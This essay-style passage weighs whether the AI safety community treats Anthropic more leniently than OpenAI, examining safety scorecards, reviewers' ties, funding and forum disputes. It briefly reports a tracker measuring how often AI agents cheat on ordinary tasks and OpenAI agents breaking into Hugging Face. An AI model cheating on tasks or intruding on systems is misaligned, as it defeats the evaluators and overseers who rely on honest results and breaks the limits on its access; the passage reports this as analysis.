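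Another commenter raised a more basic problem, which a bigger sample wouldn't fix. AI companies rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable, so outsiders can't tell what share of a company's research is on safety. Suppose two companies each run 100 projects, 20 of them on safety, and publish all 20. If one also publishes 10 of its other projects and the other publishes 40, safety makes up 67% of the first company's published research and 33% of the second's. The more secretive company looks more focused on safety, although both do the same amount of safety work.

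A count of papers also doesn't measure their quality. In the discussion of *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies*, a study by the research group IAPS, someone complained that the best available method was still to count papers and perhaps ask friends for their impressions. One of Finke's readers thought the exercise pointless because none of the companies was doing safety work that could prevent extinction.

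Finke himself said that the study's measurements were accurate but that he doubted they had much connection to what he wanted to know, and he recommended the AI Safety Index as much better. The study is still useful as a measure on which Anthropic did less well than its reputation would suggest.

### What outsiders can count or test

Some other facts need little judgement, such as whether a company publishes a system card on the day of release. Anthropic usually has, while OpenAI did not for GPT-4.1. OpenAI was ahead on whistleblowing policies. In July 2025 it was the only one of the seven companies in the index to have published its full policy, though the institute noted that it did so only after the press exposed its restrictive exit agreements. Anthropic had published its own by the 2026 edition.

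Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which is outside the safety community and has no particular stake in catastrophic risk, has also compared how much companies disclose. It awards points for specific pieces of information. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), six companies, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic, earned no points for basic information about their models, such as their size and components. This supports the view that Anthropic is more open, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's models are safer, since a company can fully describe a dangerous model.

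Tests of the models measure safety more directly. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran a pilot in which each tested the other's models for alignment. Anthropic reported signs that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini were aligned at least as well as its own, though it was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helping people misuse them. Anthropic had little reason to flatter its main rival, so its favourable findings are more believable than if OpenAI had published them. Both companies have long since replaced the models tested.

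A newer comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in November 2026 by Gray Swan, an AI safety startup that runs public tests of many companies' models. One of its tests measures how often an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1%. Three other OpenAI models ranked between Astra and the two Claude models, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

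On this test Anthropic's best models cheated about five times as often as OpenAI's best. But both companies' best models cheated far less than one of Google's models, which cheated in 62.8% of runs, and one of xAI's, which cheated in 50.9%. Two Google models were the best at resisting prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, and Anthropic's were close behind.

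Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls what it publishes. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, which is a possible conflict of interest when OpenAI's models rank first. A count of cheating is harder to skew than a letter grade, but someone still had to choose the 25 scenarios and decide what counts as cheating.

These tests also cover released models. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July included an unreleased model. Four months later, OpenAI's released models had the best scores on the test for not cheating, so a good score for a released model is weak evidence about how safely a company handles its unreleased models.

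The measures that need the least judgement therefore don't all favour the same company. Anthropic does better on disclosure, OpenAI does better on at least one important test of behaviour, and the research count doesn't show which is ahead. Anthropic's clearest lead is in the measures that rely on expert opinion, so it matters who the experts are.

### Graders who belong to the community

A scorecard from the safety community can't show that the community is unbiased. If its members think too well of Anthropic, those who grade companies may too, and their grades will then seem to justify the other members' gentler judgment of the company.

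Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The day before the report came out, one of them, Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, compared recent test results to fire alarms. The institute concedes that reviewers' backgrounds "inevitably shape their judgments".

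People with these views chose what to measure. One domain of the index covers existential safety and another covers published safety frameworks, which people in the community helped to invent and Anthropic was early to adopt. Mistral, a French company that came last, complained to Axios that the approach penalises companies that release their models openly for others to modify. Anthropic was founded and is staffed largely by members of the safety community, so it is likely to do well on that community's idea of good conduct. That idea may be right, but a high score partly reflects the priorities Anthropic shares with the graders.

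The index also rewards disclosure in domains other than the one named after it. The institute relies mainly on what companies publish, has to assume that official reports are truthful, and admits that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. For example, it can't check how well a company guards its models against theft, because companies rarely disclose this. So if OpenAI and Anthropic took the same precaution and only Anthropic wrote about it, only Anthropic would get credit.

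One indicator records whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and the December 2025 edition praised Anthropic for answering. Both companies answered in 2026, so this indicator can't explain that year's gap.

There are personal connections too, and they pull in different directions. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, is also a co-founder of the institute. He wasn't one of the reviewers, but the institute's staff choose the indicators and assemble the evidence. Sneha Revanur, who sat on all three panels, founded Encode, one of the nonprofits that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025. The institute says it picked reviewers without conflicts of interest, and that definition evidently allowed for a grievance of this kind. On the other side, Tegmark, the institute's chair, signed the open letter calling Anthropic unsafe four months after the index ranked it first. (Ranking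 a company first with a C+ is consistent with thinking it unsafe.)

The effect of one biased reviewer depends on how many others graded the same domain. Suppose one of the seven favoured Anthropic over OpenAI by a full grade point more than the evidence deserved, in every domain. If all seven graded everything, that would account for 0.14 of the 0.38 gap. But not every reviewer grades every domain. If only three graded each one, the same reviewer would account for 0.33, nearly all of the gap. A bias shared by the whole panel could have a similar effect at only about one step on the grading scale, and nobody would notice it because the reviewers would agree with one another.

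There is no sign that the OpenAI subpoena had such an effect. OpenAI sent it between the July and December 2025 editions, and its score rose from the first to the second.

The reviewers may even have been harder on Anthropic over military work. The report notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models. But the reviewers explicitly counted this against Anthropic alone, perhaps because it was the only one the press had linked to a particular atrocity.

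The best protection would be for the institute to publish each reviewer's grades, anonymously if necessary. Outsiders could then see how much the reviewers disagreed and whether the ranking would change if any one of them were removed. The institute could also black out the companies' names in the evidence it gives some reviewers, at least in documents that don't make the author obvious.

### What a better record can excuse

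The index may be right, but it ranks overall practices, and a critic usually has to judge one act. Reviewers criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between its technology and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed around 120 girls. Dario Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used the company's system. He said such a use wouldn't have crossed Anthropic's red lines, because a human made the final decision.

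The same company can publish the best safety documents and also sell a product that contributes to something terrible, though Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, treated this as a central contradiction in the index. If the reported link is real, it is just as serious despite the good documents, but it doesn't make them worse than OpenAI's.

Anthropic's record is evidence about its motives, but not about how serious an act was. If a driver with twenty clean years runs a red light and hits someone, that person is just as badly hurt. The driver's record is relevant if he says he didn't see the light, because a careful driver is more likely to be telling the truth about that.

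The record also has to be relevant to the accusation. Anthropic leads on information sharing, so it deserves some credit when it is accused of hiding something. Its good scores on privacy and safety benchmarks are hardly relevant to whether it meant to keep its promise to pause. And a critic shouldn't use the 2026 grades to excuse dropping that promise, because the reviewers had already taken it into account, and Anthropic's other good marks would then offset it twice.

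The index's finding on honesty bears most directly on motives. The institute wrote that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI made reassuring public statements that didn't match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. It didn't list Anthropic, which would be a fair reason to trust Anthropic's explanations somewhat more, except that the reviewers' evidence stopped in early June, and in October the leaked draft bill revealed a similar mismatch at Anthropic.

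## Ties, expectations and other explanations for unequal treatment

A small lead on the scorecards can justify slightly less suspicion of Anthropic's motives. It doesn't explain why critics accepted Anthropic's narrower promise to people who had signed its severance agreements, or why so few of them noticed the clause about reckless rivals in its safety framework. Some people think the real cause is personal. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

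1. Many people in the safety community have money, jobs, friendships or hopes of influence bound up with Anthropic.
2. Such ties make people judge a company more gently.
3. So the community is milder towards Anthropic than the company deserves.

The first premise is largely true. The second is plausible in general but hard to prove about any particular person. The conclusion needs more support than these premises provide, because someone with a stake in Anthropic can still be right about the company.

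### Who has ties to Anthropic, and to OpenAI

Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who both invested in Anthropic's first funding round, are among the biggest donors to AI safety work. A nonprofit that depends on their grants may have to comment on a company its donor invested in.

Moskovitz has given mostly through Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), for years by far the largest funder in the field. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded it, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works at Anthropic. A LessWrong user who distrusted the funder's judgement on AI worried even more about friendships between its senior staff and Anthropic's leaders than about the money. According to Oliver Habryka, however, METR mostly avoided Open Philanthropy's money to limit conflicts of interest.

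Career advice creates another tie, because an organisation that has sent people to a company for years has a reason to hope it was right to do so. In 2025, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good, was still recommending jobs at Anthropic. One forum user pointed out that the jobs it linked to were mostly related to safety in some way, though its job board also listed a few that would help only by making Anthropic more powerful.

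The stock-market listing made these ties much more valuable. NPR reported that each of the seven co-founders held a stake worth more than $20 billion, and that the company's 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion. That is an average of about $44 million each, though individual holdings surely vary. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day. The shares soon lost much of their value, and by 28 November Nolan valued the company at closer to $1 trillion. Even so, many people in the safety community now have very rich friends at Anthropic. Some employees have pledged to give money away, so safety nonprofits can hope for donations from them.

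The AI safety community has ties to OpenAI as well. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky joined its board. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher who often writes on LessWrong, disclosed in 2025 that about two thirds of his net worth was in OpenAI shares. Other former employees who criticise the company also earned equity there. If a stake in a company reliably softened people's judgement of it, OpenAI should have benefited too.

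### Tallinn's reply

Tallinn says people often ask him why he invests in AI if he is so worried about it. He answered in the comments on a long forum essay against Anthropic by Remmelt Ellen, a longtime organiser in the safety community. His policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He can give away more when he is richer, and he thinks his donations matter more if AI advances quickly. He also argued that Anthropic would have raised the same amount without him, perhaps on better terms, because well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money. As he understood it, the founders didn't want venture capitalists' desire for profit to shape their early strategy.

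He conceded that the criticism was fair in one respect. Some decision theorists think people should choose as if they were also choosing for everyone who reasons the way they do, and a whole group of investors staying away might make a difference even if one alone changes very little. He also said it was plausible that having investors who cared about safety had helped Anthropic recruit its first staff. He had hesitated, he said, because he risked seeming to approve of the company.

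This mainly responds to the charge that his money sped up AI. It barely addresses whether owning part of Anthropic affects his opinion of the company, or what the people he funds feel free to say. Wei Dai, a cryptographer and longtime LessWrong writer, had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, partly to avoid "becoming biased in favor of Anthropic in my thoughts and speech". Dai's caution suggests the risk of bias was foreseeable, but it isn't evidence that Tallinn became biased.

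### Why a motive is not evidence of its effect

Suppose 100 researchers have opinions about Anthropic, half favourable and half unfavourable. Anthropic offers all of them jobs or shares. Of the 50 who like the company, 20 accept, as do 5 of the 50 who dislike it, and nobody's opinion of the company changes.

| | Favourable | Unfavourable | Share favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a tie | 20 | 5 | 80% |
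| No tie | 30 | 45 | 40% |

People with ties are now twice as likely to approve of Anthropic, although the ties have had no effect on anyone. An outsider who saw only the last column might think Anthropic had bought its support.

A gap between critics with and without ties over one of Anthropic's acts would be better evidence if the same people showed no such gap over a similar act by OpenAI. It would be better still to follow individuals over time. If people became gentler soon after joining Anthropic or taking a grant from one of its investors, and harsher soon after leaving or losing the grant, selection would be a much weaker explanation. (Someone who leaves because they are disappointed would still confuse the result.)

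Nobody seems to have collected this evidence, and the individual cases point in different directions. Daniel Kokotajlo was ready to lose a fortune in OpenAI equity to criticise the company. Alex Bores attacked Anthropic's draft bill months after a group the company funds had supported his campaign. But both men resisted a motive in public, and someone who quietly gave in to one would go unnoticed.

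The timing also doesn't fit a simple financial explanation. Anthropic's shares were at their highest value yet in November 2026, when, Nolan reported, prominent former sympathizers were openly breaking with the company. But the shares mostly belonged to founders, staff and investors, and the loudest critics had few or none, so the money may still have kept shareholders and their grantees quiet.

Habryka thinks Open Philanthropy stopped minding criticism of OpenAI after the fight over Altman's firing in 2023, because it had no goodwill left there to protect. He said criticising Anthropic was still "slightly risky" for people who wanted grants. They could mix praise with complaints, but telling the company it was harmful or ought to stop would look like poor judgement. He thought the funder had once been much worse about this and had become more reasonable.

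If he is right, people could have learned to treat the two companies differently without holding shares in either. But he was giving his impression of a funder that, by his own account, would no longer support his organisation, and he gave no example of a grant lost because of a post about Anthropic. He also said Open Philanthropy had worse problems, such as its reluctance to fund anyone on the political right. Correspondence showing that even one applicant was rejected over such a post would be stronger evidence than diagrams of who is married to whom.

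### Judging Anthropic by the reason it was founded

In his essay, Ellen instead complains that the community argues about particular releases and policies but no longer asks whether Anthropic has done what it was founded to do, which was to put safety first and set an example that others would follow. He thinks it hasn't, and that its founders were already speeding up AI before Anthropic existed.

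Much of Ellen's evidence is about OpenAI, where Dario Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. Ellen relies on a book by the journalist Karen Hao, who reports that Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new supercomputer from Microsoft, while some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. Amodei argued that OpenAI should make its model bigger as fast as possible but not release it immediately, so that its lead over rivals would give it time to make the model safe.

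Most of Anthropic's future founders also worked on a 2020 paper about scaling laws, which describe how a model improves with greater size, more data and more computing power for training. Ellen thinks publishing these results encouraged competitors to scale up faster. Ellen also guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and might not have managed this without Amodei's circle. In Hao's account, Google's leaders resisted pooling their resources for one giant model until ChatGPT frightened them.

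GPT-3 is a useful test because it is part of both companies' histories. Several of Anthropic's founders built the model before they left OpenAI, yet some people blame OpenAI for starting the race and see Anthropic's founders as the people who left in protest. A critic can give the founders credit for leaving, and can think they became wiser, but can't blame OpenAI alone for GPT-3. Critics have also spent years comparing OpenAI with the nonprofit it set out to be, and Ellen reasonably wants them to compare Anthropic with its founding purpose in the same way.

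His answer is less convincing than his question. He acknowledges that the essay isn't a balanced analysis and leaves out good things Anthropic's people have done. He also notes that Ilya Sutskever was officially in charge of scaling and that other leaders supported it, so it's hard to say how much difference Amodei made. One reader thought there was little evidence that anyone could have prevented these advances.

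Another reader argued that if everyone who fears AI avoids building it, only people who don't care about the danger will build it, and that a small delay doesn't justify that outcome. Someone who believes this has an honest reason to welcome Anthropic. But the same argument would support working at OpenAI, which also needs employees who worry about extinction. Anyone who accepts it for Anthropic but rejects it for OpenAI needs another reason, such as evidence that worried employees have more influence at Anthropic.

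### Whether critics of Anthropic have to prove more

In November 2025 Mikhail Samin, who writes and campaigns about AI risk, published a long post on LessWrong arguing that Anthropic was untrustworthy and would remain so unless its governance changed. He collected many of the complaints about its lobbying, frontier models and promises. Ngo replied that it was worth having the evidence of "shady things" in one place, but that he distrusted how Samin had assembled it.

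Ngo said a good critic identifies a standard of behaviour and compares the company with it. He found the word "untrustworthy" far too vague, because Samin could have meant less trustworthy than other AI companies, than companies in general, or than an ordinary person. Ngo also wanted the post to discuss whether leaders had deceived people or just changed their minds. He advised readers to treat it as a collection of links and mostly ignore the story connecting them.

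Samin asked Ngo to name any unfair passage and offered to correct mistakes. He argued that a simple conclusion can still be true, and that a system with many parts can still be untrustworthy as a whole. He also rewrote Ngo's criticism so that it applied to Ngo's own comment, which he said was aimed at lowering trust in Samin instead of finding out the facts.

One of Ngo's examples was Samin's statement that Anthropic was now basically as focused on selling products as OpenAI was. Ngo said the companies might differ greatly in how much staff, executive time or computing power they gave to this work, and he couldn't tell whether Samin had information about any of that. He had similar doubts about a claim that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark "would have known" something. Ngo was right to ask in these cases, because readers couldn't distinguish what Samin had found out from what he had inferred.

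But much of the argument was about Samin. Ngo had noticed a pattern of careless criticism in Samin's earlier posts, and wondered whether coming from Russia had made him quick to assume that powerful institutions act in bad faith. Samin said attacks based on his origin were not okay. Another reader thought guessing about people's psychology was useless. To that reader, the post was valuable for showing that Anthropic had made statements and then violated them, and the important question was whether to expect the company to keep its word next time.

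Ngo acknowledged that his standard made criticism harder, and he sympathised with Samin's frustration that people seemed to be "naively trusting Anthropic". But he thought outsiders underestimate how many things the leaders of an AI company have to manage at once, and how easily even trustworthy people can get a few of them wrong. He didn't know how to balance the two concerns, and added that the community had historically been too trusting.

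Ngo had most of his wealth in OpenAI shares, so he had little financial reason to ask for more careful criticism of Anthropic. He also doesn't seem to have invented the standard to protect Anthropic, since he had made similar complaints about an attack by Samin on Habryka, an attack on a biotech startup that worked with OpenAI, and *Situational Awareness*, a widely read essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner that Ngo thought promoted an AI race. He disclosed that he was friends with the startup's founders and that its success might slightly raise the value of his OpenAI shares. He therefore had a motive to defend the startup, but his complaint was much the same as the one he made about criticism of Anthropic.

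That clears Ngo of an obvious double standard, but the community could still have one. Seven months earlier, a reviewer on LessWrong had called OpenAI "very untrustworthy on AI safety" without saying compared with whom. If readers accept that phrase about OpenAI but ask for a definition when someone applies it to Anthropic, critics of Anthropic have more to prove. However, the reviewer used the phrase in passing, while Samin built a whole post around the charge against Anthropic. Ngo said he expects more of posts than of comments, and more of strong headline claims than of weak ones, which would justify some of the difference in treatment.

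His point about busy leaders also has to apply to both companies. Altman was busy too when he signed papers that threatened former employees' equity. A critic who attributes Anthropic's mistakes to overwork and OpenAI's to dishonesty is using two standards, unless the documents show a difference. And people who say they trust Anthropic rarely state what they are comparing it with, though "trustworthy" is as vague as "untrustworthy".

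One way to avoid arguing over the leaders' character is to ask what would happen if they were wrong. A commenter thought it extremely implausible that Anthropic's leaders were coordinating to deceive their staff, and was more concerned about ordinary failures, such as biased beliefs, self-serving accounts of events and tasks nobody got round to. Samin agreed that this was closer to his own view. He said he wanted people to trust Amodei and Clark somewhat less and to press for governance that would work even if the leaders weren't trustworthy.

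That complaint meets Ngo's requirement quite well, because outsiders can check it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint four of Anthropic's seven directors and is meant to protect the company's mission. But as NPR reported after the listing, the seven co-founders could dissolve the trust if they all agreed and a majority of voting shareholders backed them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School described how founders and employees might side against the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model. Outsiders can examine control of OpenAI, or any other company, in the same way without first judging its chief executive's character.

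### Whether Anthropic should meet a higher standard

Some critics, like the organisers of *The MisAnthropic Statement*, defend unequal treatment because Anthropic presents itself as the responsible company and benefits from doing so. They think it should therefore meet a higher standard. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* noted that the company's filing for the listing described a "virtuous cycle" in which each Claude helps to build the next. Anthropic was presenting this to investors as an advantage, although it is very close to what the company warns everyone else about.

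Dario Amodei described the benefit in his second essay on pacing AI, quoted by Mowshowitz. He wrote that many recruits joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason, and says those companies then nearly always become much more interested in adopting the practice. Anthropic calls this strategy a "race to the top".

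If it works as he says, there is a good reason, unrelated to hypocrisy, to be stricter with Anthropic. A company that others copy can do more harm by lowering its standards, because its rivals may lower theirs too. By the same reasoning, Anthropic should get extra credit when others copy something good it does. Mowshowitz found the strategy appealing in some ways, but worried that applicants might praise a practice just to look like a good fit, and that Anthropic's idea of the top was still "woefully inadequate".

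Critics who hold a company to its word can easily end up punishing it for having given its word. Suppose one company promises to test each model for eight weeks and tests its latest for six, while another promises nothing and tests for two. Critics should tell the first company that it broke a promise, ask for the missing two weeks and believe it less next time. If other people relied on the promise, such as lawmakers who decided no law was needed, critics should count that harm too. But the second company's model was still tested less, and if critics direct all their anger at the first company, they teach both companies to promise nothing.

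Holding Anthropic to a higher standard therefore makes sense when judging its honesty and the effects of the example it sets, but much less when judging how dangerous it is. A critic can also be stricter about Anthropic's promises and more lenient about its motives. Both habits come from taking the company's account of itself seriously, and they could partly cancel out in a count of harsh and mild remarks.

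### Explanations that need no bias

Some people have information that outsiders lack. An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 replied to Ellen that many of the essay's factual claims were wrong, and that he would have quit and spoken out years ago if he had agreed with it. He said he had detailed views based partly on non-public information but no time to set them out. People who know him may reasonably give that some weight, but strangers can't check it. Some former Anthropic employees also signed secret promises not to criticise the company.

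He had at least tried to keep his own interests from swaying him. Before joining, and as new issues arose, he wrote down what would make him leave, and decided that his pay and his pledged donations wouldn't count as reasons to stay. One condition for leaving was a severe or wilful violation of the Responsible Scaling Policy, or misleading the public about it. After Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, another user asked what could count as a violation if that didn't. The question was fair, because a condition like this is useful only if the person who set it can say what would meet it.

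Anthropic's people also answer their critics. Mowshowitz called it "amazingly great" that Amodei replied to Nathan Calvin at length, and wished everyone would do the same. Amodei had answered Calvin's accusations by listing costly decisions, including strict filters on biology questions, a delay to Claude Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. He said a suspicious person could find an ulterior motive for each of them. Mowshowitz agreed that the decisions had been expensive and didn't think they were schemes, but he believed circumstances had forced several of them. Amodei's reply didn't win the argument, though it probably made the discussion friendlier.

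Other people may sound mild because they hope to change the company from inside. During the fight over SB 1047, one LessWrong writer found it hard to interpret the changes Anthropic wanted without cynicism. The writer said so in a document for Anthropic's employees and only much later posted part of it publicly. The writer had also complained to several employees at a happy hour. Private criticism like this doesn't appear in comparisons of public posts, so the public record probably understates how much criticism Anthropic receives.

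Whether that is favouritism depends on how the writer would handle a complaint about OpenAI. It makes sense to raise concerns privately with a company that listens and to go public when a company doesn't. But the public then hears more about OpenAI's faults than Anthropic's, even if the writer thinks equally badly of both. A private complaint can also easily replace a public one, especially when the people receiving it are friends.

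Finally, people disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic looks great to someone who thinks the problems are difficult but within reach of its methods, because success then depends on competence and caring about safety. If the problems are far beyond those methods, the outlook is grim for everyone. People who think the methods could work have good reason to care which company is more careful, while those who think the problems are far harder may agree about every fact in Anthropic's record and still see little point in being gentler with it.
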